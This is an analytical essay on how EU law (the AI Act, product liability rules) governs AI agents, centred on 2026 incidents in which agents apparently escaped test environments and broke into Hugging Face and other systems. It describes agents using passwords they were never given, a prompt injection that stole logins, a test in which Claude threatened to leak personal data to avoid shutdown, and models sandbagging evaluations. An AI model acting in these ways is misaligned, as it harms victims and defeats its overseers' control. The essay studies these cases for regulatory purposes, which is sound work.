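A customer that becomes the provider may know very little about how the agent works. The 2026 amendments to the Act therefore require the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not become high-risk. One sentence in the instructions can therefore exempt the original provider from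 both the high-risk rules and the duty to help a customer who ignores that sentence. This is fair to a provider whose customer has broken the terms, but it does little for the job applicants.

Firms that make tools for AI agents are mostly outside the Act. For example, a company that connects agents to a payment service is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, even though its tool may make an agent's mistakes expensive.

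A customer may also retrain the model. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Commission's guidelines treat the customer as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. Changing how a model behaves takes far less compute. In 2023 researchers undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples. The threshold is therefore a very poor guide to changes in how a model tends to behave, though it may be reasonable for changes in capability.

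### When does changed behaviour become a new product?

The Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. This matters mainly for high-risk systems, so consider the recruitment version of the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* separates the ways in which its behaviour could change:

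- **Adapting within known limits.** The agent chooses among documented tools, looks up files or uses what it has learned earlier in a session. If the provider tested and documented this, it is not a modification.
- **Learning that changes the model.** The provider updates the weights using data from real applicants. This may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.
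- **Drift.** The agent accumulates notes from one session to the next or finds new ways to combine its tools, until it behaves in ways nobody assessed. The weights may not have changed at all.

Drift, where an agent's behavior changes gradually without anyone releasing an update, is the hardest case. Suppose an AI hiring agent keeps notes on which candidates the recruiter rejects, and after four months it starts rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment history.

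The general EU test for software changes, in the Commission's Blue Guide, does not fit this case well. A change creates a new product if it alters the original functions or performance in a way the maker did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. The recruitment agent might meet the first two conditions, but the employer keeps using the copy it already has. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

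The paper proposes that the provider save and compare versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules. The provider would also regularly check the agent's behaviour against the original assessment, and a large enough difference would trigger a new one. How well this works depends on how much data the provider has. If an agent originally took one forbidden action per 1,000 tasks, three in the next 1,000 would be weak evidence of a change, because three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Thirty in 10,000 tasks would almost never occur by chance. A large provider could therefore detect a tripled rate within days, if it can recognise forbidden actions in its logs, while a small employer running its own copy might need years.

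*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that providers cannot lawfully market high-risk agents whose drift they cannot trace. It presents this as current law, but the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The conclusion is persuasive as an interpretation of those requirements, because a provider that cannot tell whether its agent has changed cannot show that the agent still complies. A provider could describe the agent's future behaviour so broadly that almost any change would count as foreseen, but it would then have to show that the agent complies across that whole range.

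The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The guidelines could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating whether a change that nobody made deliberately can count as a modification.

### Are the existing duties enough?

Gardhouse and Oueslati think the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They organise their case around five challenges concerning performance, misuse, privacy, equity and human oversight.

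The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The Act also requires robustness, which is a more promising idea, but explains it mainly in terms of technical faults and backup systems. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. No component had failed in either case, so a backup system would not have helped.

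In one case of misuse, attackers hid instructions in a web page that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details. The Act places specific duties to prevent misuse on developers of the most advanced models, but only general cybersecurity requirements on agent providers. Agents also raise a privacy problem because they continually gather information in one setting and use it in another, while the Act's data rules are written for a fixed set of training data. Equity is a further concern because the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights does not cover most private employers, even when an agent manages their whole recruitment process.

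Performance and oversight are central to loss of control, while privacy and equity have little to do with it. Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk, which is where the Act is strongest. The ordinary office agent is not high-risk, though it may run on such a model.

The Commission is more confident in the existing rules. It points to the systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice, but describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". A 2025 report by The Future Society, a research organisation, set out how the Act's duties could work along the value chain. The model developer would build the basic safeguards, the agent's provider would adapt them, and the deployer would apply them in daily use. This division is sensible, but even that report said the technical standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from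 agents". Amin Oueslati, one of its two authors, later co-wrote the 2026 critiques.

Other EU safety laws do not fill the gap for the office agent. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods, probably does not extend to software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it aims to protect systems against attack and does not require an agent that is working normally to avoid harming people. The paper therefore advises providers to start by listing all the actions their agent can take in the outside world, the data it handles and the people it affects. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, would move oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. Both proposals start from what agents do, which is a better basis for rules on loss of control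 than the use a provider advertises.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Liability law applies after harm has occurred, so it does not need to classify an agent in advance. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for damage its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

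Suppose a property company tells its AI agent to cut the energy bill. The agent finds the password for a building's heating controls in an old email and turns the heating off in January. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a flaw in the model made the agent defective, the tenant can also claim against the model's developer as the maker of a component. The tenant could recover the full amount from either company.

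A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects the product. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm the behaviour causes. This is probably the clearest provision in EU law on who pays when a system does something nobody asked for, and it applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

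The old directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it released the product. That defence remains, except for defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates within the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else. If the provider sold the agent in January 2027 and replaced its model in June, it would be liable for a defect that came with the new model.

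The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is in the provider's logs. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the provider does not comply. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption based on safety rules will rarely help with the office agent, because few such rules apply to an agent that is not high-risk.

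The provider could also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the provider controlled the agent. Developers may well rely on this defence, because existing tests miss some misaligned behaviour. The defence should weaken over time. After the incidents of 2026, for example, it would be hard to argue that no one could have known that agents sometimes use passwords they were never given.

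### Harm from products that never reached the market

A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This could protect a developer whose agent escapes during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a related question from Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels. If manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, is it enough for an AI company to say it didn't want this to happen, or should someone examine what the company did to prevent it?

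Under a 2001 judgment on the old directive, internal use of a product is not always a defence. A Danish hospital had made its own fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and a defect in the fluid made the kidney unusable. The hospital argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected this because the hospital had used the fluid in treating a patient. However, the court also said that the old directive did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before manufacturing was complete. A developer could argue that this exclusion applies to an agent that breaks out of a test.

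The new directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A claimant could argue that a company testing an agent in Paris is using it commercially, but the argument would fail for a test run entirely in California. The escape defence is therefore fairly strong for most of today's leading developers.

The limits on who can claim matter even more. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data they do not use professionally. Property used only for business is excluded. The tenant can claim for the furniture, but the supplier whose billing system the office agent entered cannot claim for the discount. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed under the directive even if OpenAI's agents had been on sale.

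### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Businesses have to rely on national law instead, which usually means proving that someone was at fault. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier for any type of victim or damage. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one.

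In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. After the incidents of 2026, four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei, warned of "legislative gaps", according to The New Indian Express. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told the same outlet that if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

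Reviving the old proposal would only partly solve this. The supplier would still have to prove fault, and it might find none, because the office agent's owner gave a reasonable instruction and the provider may have met all its duties. The proposal would be more useful against a developer that tested hacking agents without adequate isolation, because the fault is easier to identify.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar, recommended it for high-risk AI systems in a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. But the office agent is not high-risk, so a rule limited to that category would not cover it, and legislators would do better to base strict liability on what an agent has permission to do. They would also have to ensure that somebody can pay compensation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that traditional insurers have been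 withdrawing from AI coverage through broad exclusions, since a system's risks can change faster than insurers can recalculate them. Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament suggested for robots in 2017, would be difficult to introduce while insurers are unwilling to sell it.

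## The 2026 incidents and the first test of the AI Act

Companies cannot claim compensation under the EU's product liability rules, so those rules do not help the companies whose systems AI agents entered in 2026. The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models might still apply to the agents' developers. Those rules had already applied for a year when the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened about three weeks earlier, so it and several similar incidents became the first test of what the rules cover.

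### What the agents reached

Three of the known incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In the spring, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they made about 18,000 posts over two months.

In May, agents reached RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI could not confirm this and said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

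The harm at Hugging Face in July is better established. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to one another. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were and was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner data. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

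Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Soares reports that on 18 September Google said a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a similar test.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026), many observers took this as an attempt to blame a rogue AI for decisions by executives and engineers. The wording matters less under Article 55 of the AI Act than it might in a criminal court, because Article 55 places its duties on the company. The Commission has to establish whether OpenAI assessed and reduced the risk, not whether the agents were to blame.

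### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The companies have a simple defence, because the Act's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it to someone, which a company whose agent escapes from a test has not done. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say the research exemption covers such testing.

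The Commission disagrees, but it has given more than one reason. It told Soares's outlet, Tech Policy Press, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", as its guidelines already stated. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower answer from a Commission official, who said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

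If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, OpenAI should have assessed the risk of an escape before it started the test. If they begin with the escape, the Act required OpenAI to report the incident and limit the damage but not to prevent it, and the duty to assess risk came too late to be much use.

The narrower answer also has little support in the text, because the definition of placing on the market does not mention effects. If a prototype car rolls out of a factory and hits a pedestrian, the accident may be a very good reason to regulate prototypes, but it doesn't mean the manufacturer has started selling the car.

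Stegmüller points out in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world test when the agents reached a real company. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. This describes a planned trial, such as testing a recruitment system on real applicants. The exception fits OpenAI's case poorly because OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a test site.

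By December the Commission seemed to be relying on the broader view. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could be considered a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory works only if the companies had to assess the risk while the research was under way.

Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. The Commission has said publicly that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who warned of legislative gaps, nevertheless thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that it can obtain access to models, evaluate them and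 require safeguards, though he spoke of restrictions and recalls for models "placed on the EU market". He also wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible behaviour by companies.

The lifecycle reading is the better one for unreleased models, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from development. A court could still reject it, because the duty falls on a "provider", a term defined partly by placing a model on the market.

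### The same break-in by two models

Suppose a company in California tests the hacking skills of two models. Model A has been on sale in the EU since March. Model B comes from a new pre-training run, and the company has never released it. In July each model escapes its test environment and copies internal files and passwords from a software firm in Lyon.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
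| Does the research exclusion apply? | Probably not, because the model is already on the market | Yes, unless the escape ends it |
| Did the company have to assess the risk of an escape before the test? | Yes | Only if the duties cover the whole lifecycle |
| Must the company report the break-in? | Yes, if the harm is serious enough | Only if the Commission is right that the Act applies, and the harm is serious enough |
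| Can the Commission have the model recalled? | Yes | There is nothing to recall |

The firm in Lyon suffers the same harm from both models, but the clearer duties apply to the released one, even though a developer's unreleased models are usually its most capable. The period before release can also be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

A single incident may involve models with different legal status. OpenAI said that a combination of its models drove the Hugging Face break-in. If any of them was already on the EU market, or came from the same pre-training run as one that was, OpenAI had duties for that model regardless of the status of the others.

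Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Model B case, for example, could go unreported, because if the company used no released model in the test, it could say that Article 55 never applied. California's SB 53 has other limits, but it does cover risks from internal use.

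The Commission's narrower theory would also exclude some victims. If Model B had broken into a Texas firm with no European customers, it would have left the test environment, but an effect on the EU market would be hard to show. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so the answer there may depend on whose data and systems the agents reached.

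### Which incidents are serious enough to report?

Even when Article 55 clearly applies, a company has to report only "serious incidents", which the Act defines by results such as a death or serious damage to property. The definition also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper (2025), which adds that industry has broadly criticized the Act for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined. The report must also cover possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

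None of OpenAI's three incidents fits the definition easily:

| Incident | Known harm | Who noticed first? | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | None that anyone has measured | Outside researchers | Sources disagree |
| RubyGems, May | Disputed | Outside researchers | No, as of 18 September |
| Hugging Face, July | Access to internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face | Yes |

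The Hugging Face break-in is the most likely of the incidents to count as serious. The data theft might qualify as harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the data were personal. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI first had a reasonable suspicion on 19 July, when it noticed unusual activity on its own side, its report was due by 24 July.

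The wiki is a harder case because, as The Next Web points out, no deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm. Citing Reuters, The Next Web also reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki. Regnier would not say when it arrived. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident. The Next Web's version is probably right, because it quotes a named official discussing the report, but neither version shows that OpenAI reported promptly. The agents had used the wiki in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company said anything in public.

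The Commission confirmed that it knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, as covering only incidents as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents were carrying out harmless tasks, as OpenAI says, the company had nothing serious to report. If the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, it might still fall outside the definition because a failed attack has no result. The AI Office would learn the most from a report when, as here, the company and outside researchers disagree about what the agents did.

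Outsiders noticed all three incidents before OpenAI told anyone about them. The Code's reporting duty has a serious weakness because it depends on what the company knows. A company that monitors its agents badly has less to report, and more time to report it, because the deadlines start only when it becomes aware of an incident. The Commission could reduce the incentive to monitor badly by treating poor monitoring as a breach of the duty to assess and reduce risk.

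The victim's duties are clearer. According to Mondaq, an organisation has the same duty to notify a personal data breach whether a person or an AI agent caused it. But victims can describe only what happened on their own systems. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it could not identify the model behind it or explain what OpenAI had been testing.

### Should disclosure protect a company?

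In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In practice, companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

Some experts worry that harsher rules would make companies disclose less. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems because they expect a report to bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the situation to product recalls, where a company sometimes finds a defect that neither customers nor regulators could have seen. Buie-Moltz (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

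The Commission has partly accepted this reasoning. It published a template for reports in November 2025 and made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a report can still lead to an investigation into the incident.

Laseter's worry is reasonable, but outside researchers had to uncover both the wiki and RubyGems incidents, which is good evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. The Commission's choice of cases will also affect what companies do. The proceedings Bloomberg describes concern incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed themselves. If the Commission fined companies for incidents they reported but took no action over those they kept quiet about, other companies would learn to keep quiet. It could avoid this by punishing late or missing reports at least as severely as the failures companies report on time.

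### From the first requests to the planned proceedings

The detailed procedure for using the Commission's enforcement powers took effect eight days after the powers did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it demanded information from leading developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them at the time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She later said that the Commission had sent security questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć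 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, how outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor their use. The Commission's interest in secure isolation is encouraging because it matters most for hacking tests, which usually take place before release.

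On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page says that the experts also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The panel has a formal role in enforcement because it can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can then evaluate the model concerned.

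Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin.

The sources differ on the timetable for these questions. Bloomberg says the Commission contacted both companies in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* mentions two requests to each company, without giving their dates, and says the replies arrived on 24 November. One of the two may have been the general request from August, but the Commission may also have sent further questions in November. KultureGeek reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and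 Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point it had neither announced proceedings nor imposed a penalty. Opening proceedings would cause political trouble, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

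### From questions to recalls and fines

A request for information is the mildest measure, but a company can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company has to give them access. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk.

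If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to add safeguards. It can also require the company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings, access to the file and a chance to reply in writing.

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the company that tested Models A and B had a turnover of €12 billion in the previous financial year, the maximum would be €360 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €400 million, 3% is €12 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

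A later decision can raise the maximum fine for a company that is growing quickly. If the larger company's turnover rose to €30 billion the following year and the Commission took a year longer to decide, the maximum would be €900 million. This assumes that the relevant year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition law. The actual fine could be far lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

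A recall would do little about Model B. Recalling a bench saw works because customers have the dangerous saws, but no customer has a copy of Model B, which is dangerous inside the company's own laboratory. Even recalling Model A would only take it away from European users, and the company could keep testing it in California.

Another problem, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares, is that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. He therefore thinks it is more important to ask which powers could prevent the next incident. He suggests that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems. This would be much more useful than a recall, because an agent without internet access could not break into another company online. But the Commission could impose this restriction on an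 unreleased model only if the Act applies to that model, which again depends on how the dispute over testing is resolved.

The Commission could avoid the dispute if the company cooperated. When a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. OpenAI could commit to isolating every hacking test from the internet, whether or not the model was on sale, and to letting an outside expert check the isolation beforehand. The Commission could then enforce those commitments for Model B without waiting years for a court ruling. This may be the most useful result the proceedings could realistically produce, but a company would offer such commitments only if the threat of a fine were credible.

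A more direct proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Buie-Moltz reports that it would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. Unlike a recall, a shutdown order can in principle work on a model inside a laboratory.

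### Who does the work in Brussels?

The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024, and by 2025 the Office had more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of its units specialises in AI safety, and the Code's drafters wanted to expand that unit to 100 people.

Reading the companies' reports should be manageable. If ten companies each have two models that need an updated report every six months, they will submit 40 reports a year. If three people spend a month on each report, the work takes 120 person-months a year, or ten full-time staff.

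Evaluating the models is much harder. The AI Office needs people who can bring out abilities that a model may not show in an ordinary test, and AI companies can usually pay them far more. According to TVN24, Virkkunen has acknowledged that the models are becoming harder to assess and that the work requires talent, expertise and time. Benifei wants the Commission to give the Office political backing and the resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

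Outsiders uncovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and Hugging Face detected its own break-in. To find out about the next incident early, the Office would need regular access to the logs of companies' internal tests, not just more evaluators. Those logs are the records a company can most easily withhold by arguing that the Act does not cover research.

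## Do systemic-risk rules treat models as agents?

In August 2026 the Commission asked leading AI developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. A regulator would not ask this about an ordinary tool. The Code of Practice has several requirements of the same kind, although the law behind it treats a model as something a company places on the market. The EU may therefore have started regulating the most advanced models as agents without saying so, depending on what "agent" means.

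### Three meanings of "agent"

A *legal subject* has rights or duties of its own, as the European Parliament's proposed "electronic persons" would have had. Legal subjects need not be human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan. She traces non-human legal persons over two thousand years, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. She argues that AI agents reverse this arrangement, because they act in practice but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human answers for them.

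An *intentional agent* has beliefs, desires and purposes, as a person does. Criminal law often depends on these. For example, someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake is not a thief, even though the owner loses the umbrella either way.

A *goal-directed system* changes its behaviour to reach an outcome despite obstacles. In 1890 the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn towards a magnet only press against a card placed in their way, but Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. The office agent resembles Romeo because it looked for a way to cut the software bill and found a supplier's password. An observer can test for goal-directedness by blocking one route and recording whether the system finds another, without knowing anything about its inner life.

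Something can be an agent in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, a company is a legal subject without a single mind, and a tiger will search its fence for a gap even though it has no legal duties. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) draws a related distinction between an AI system's legal status and how courts attribute its conduct. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and concludes that this approach serves the practical functions of legal personhood without making the system a legal person.

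The systemic-risk rules clearly do not make models legal subjects, but it is disputed whether the rules treat models as goal-directed, and whether doing so means attributing intentions to them.

### Evidence that the drafters conceded agency

The Code treats a model's own propensities as a source of risk, whereas the Act's rules on high-risk systems focus on how people use the system. The Code also refers to power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals, which people don't usually attribute to tools.

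The Code's glossary is better evidence. Samwald and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", a definition that doesn't require intention. But they also include behaviour "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight", such as a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing badly on it. They don't put "goals" in quotation marks, as they do with some other psychological terms.

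Some of the duties also make little sense for an ordinary product. A company must describe the limits of its safeguards, and one limit the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. A carmaker fixing a brake fault faces no such problem, because brakes cannot learn to hide faults. The Code also suggests removing training data that might lead to "unfaithful" reasoning traces, meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

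The drafters had experimental evidence for these worries, and more has appeared since. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that managers planned to shut the model down. Claude reasoned that it could not pursue the goal offline, and threatened to disclose personal information it had found unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had set up the situation, but the model still changed its behaviour to get round an obstacle, which is all that goal-directedness requires. This holds even if, as a sceptic could say, the model was reproducing the plot of a thriller.

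### Evidence that they did not

Article 55 and the Code place all their duties on companies. If a model deceives its testers, the model breaks no rule, but the company may have broken one by testing it badly. The Act also defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and reach, so a model could pose a systemic risk without pursuing any goal.

Faroldi finds systemic risk "conceptually continuous" with ordinary product risk and traces the term to financial regulation, where it means failures that cascade from one institution to another. Financial regulators worry about such failures without assuming that the banking system is an agent.

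Propensities do not prove much by themselves either. Some cars tend to roll over in sharp turns, and nobody thinks that makes them agents.

Laws have also long regulated hazards that spread by themselves. The EU's 2009 directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms covers laboratory work even if the result will never be sold. The laboratory must assess the risks, assign the work to one of four classes and apply matching containment measures. Work in the two highest classes needs official consent before it starts. The laboratory must immediately report a significant accidental release that could be hazardous, even if it has harmed no one yet. These rules do not attribute aims to the micro-organisms, and they cover internal use and near misses more clearly than the AI Act does.

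Animals are a closer comparison because they have aims. Under Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, a private keeper needs a licence for an animal such as a tiger, and the council can grant one only if the accommodation will prevent its escape. The keeper has to plan for an animal that tries to get out, but under the law it doesn't matter whether the tiger meant to escape.

Rules on micro-organisms show that a duty to contain something need not imply that it has goals, but the law can also take goals into account while placing every duty on people, as rules on tigers do. A capable AI agent is more like the tiger because it could look for a way out, for example by searching old emails for the laboratory's door code. A bacterium can evolve resistance to a disinfectant, but it cannot plan an escape.

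### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain how courts could deal with such systems. They assume that current AI lacks human-like intentions, so a company could escape liability that depends on a state of mind by having AI do what an employee would otherwise have done.

They offer two solutions already familiar in law. Courts can ascribe an intention to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they can apply an objective standard, asking whether the people who designed, trained or used the program took reasonable care. In both cases, people and companies remain responsible.

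Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers what a person actually thought. American courts, for example, make it hard for public figures to win defamation cases because speakers who feared being sued for honest mistakes might keep quiet. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits, so this reason for leniency does not apply to it. If a chatbot invents crimes that someone supposedly committed, Ayres and Balkin would compare it to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist.

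This is a convincing answer to who should pay, and it shows that courts can use the word "intend" without claiming that the machine has a mind. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability through systems that lack personhood. But a presumption about foreseeable consequences helps least when an agent finds a method nobody expected, and it comes too late to help an engineer decide how strong the safeguards should be.

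### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a machine's goals before anything has gone wrong. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People take the *physical stance* when they work out the effects of physical laws. They take the *design stance* when they assume that the thing will work as designed, as they do with an alarm clock. They take the *intentional stance* when they assume that it has certain beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. Dennett's best-known example was a chess computer. Its opponent cannot trace the circuits during a game, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win.

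Suppose a firm blocks the office agent's access to a supplier's website. The firm might expect an error message if it takes the design stance, but if it takes the intentional stance, it would expect the agent to try a saved copy of the page, another website or a colleague's login. If the second prediction is usually better, the firm should restrict those routes too.

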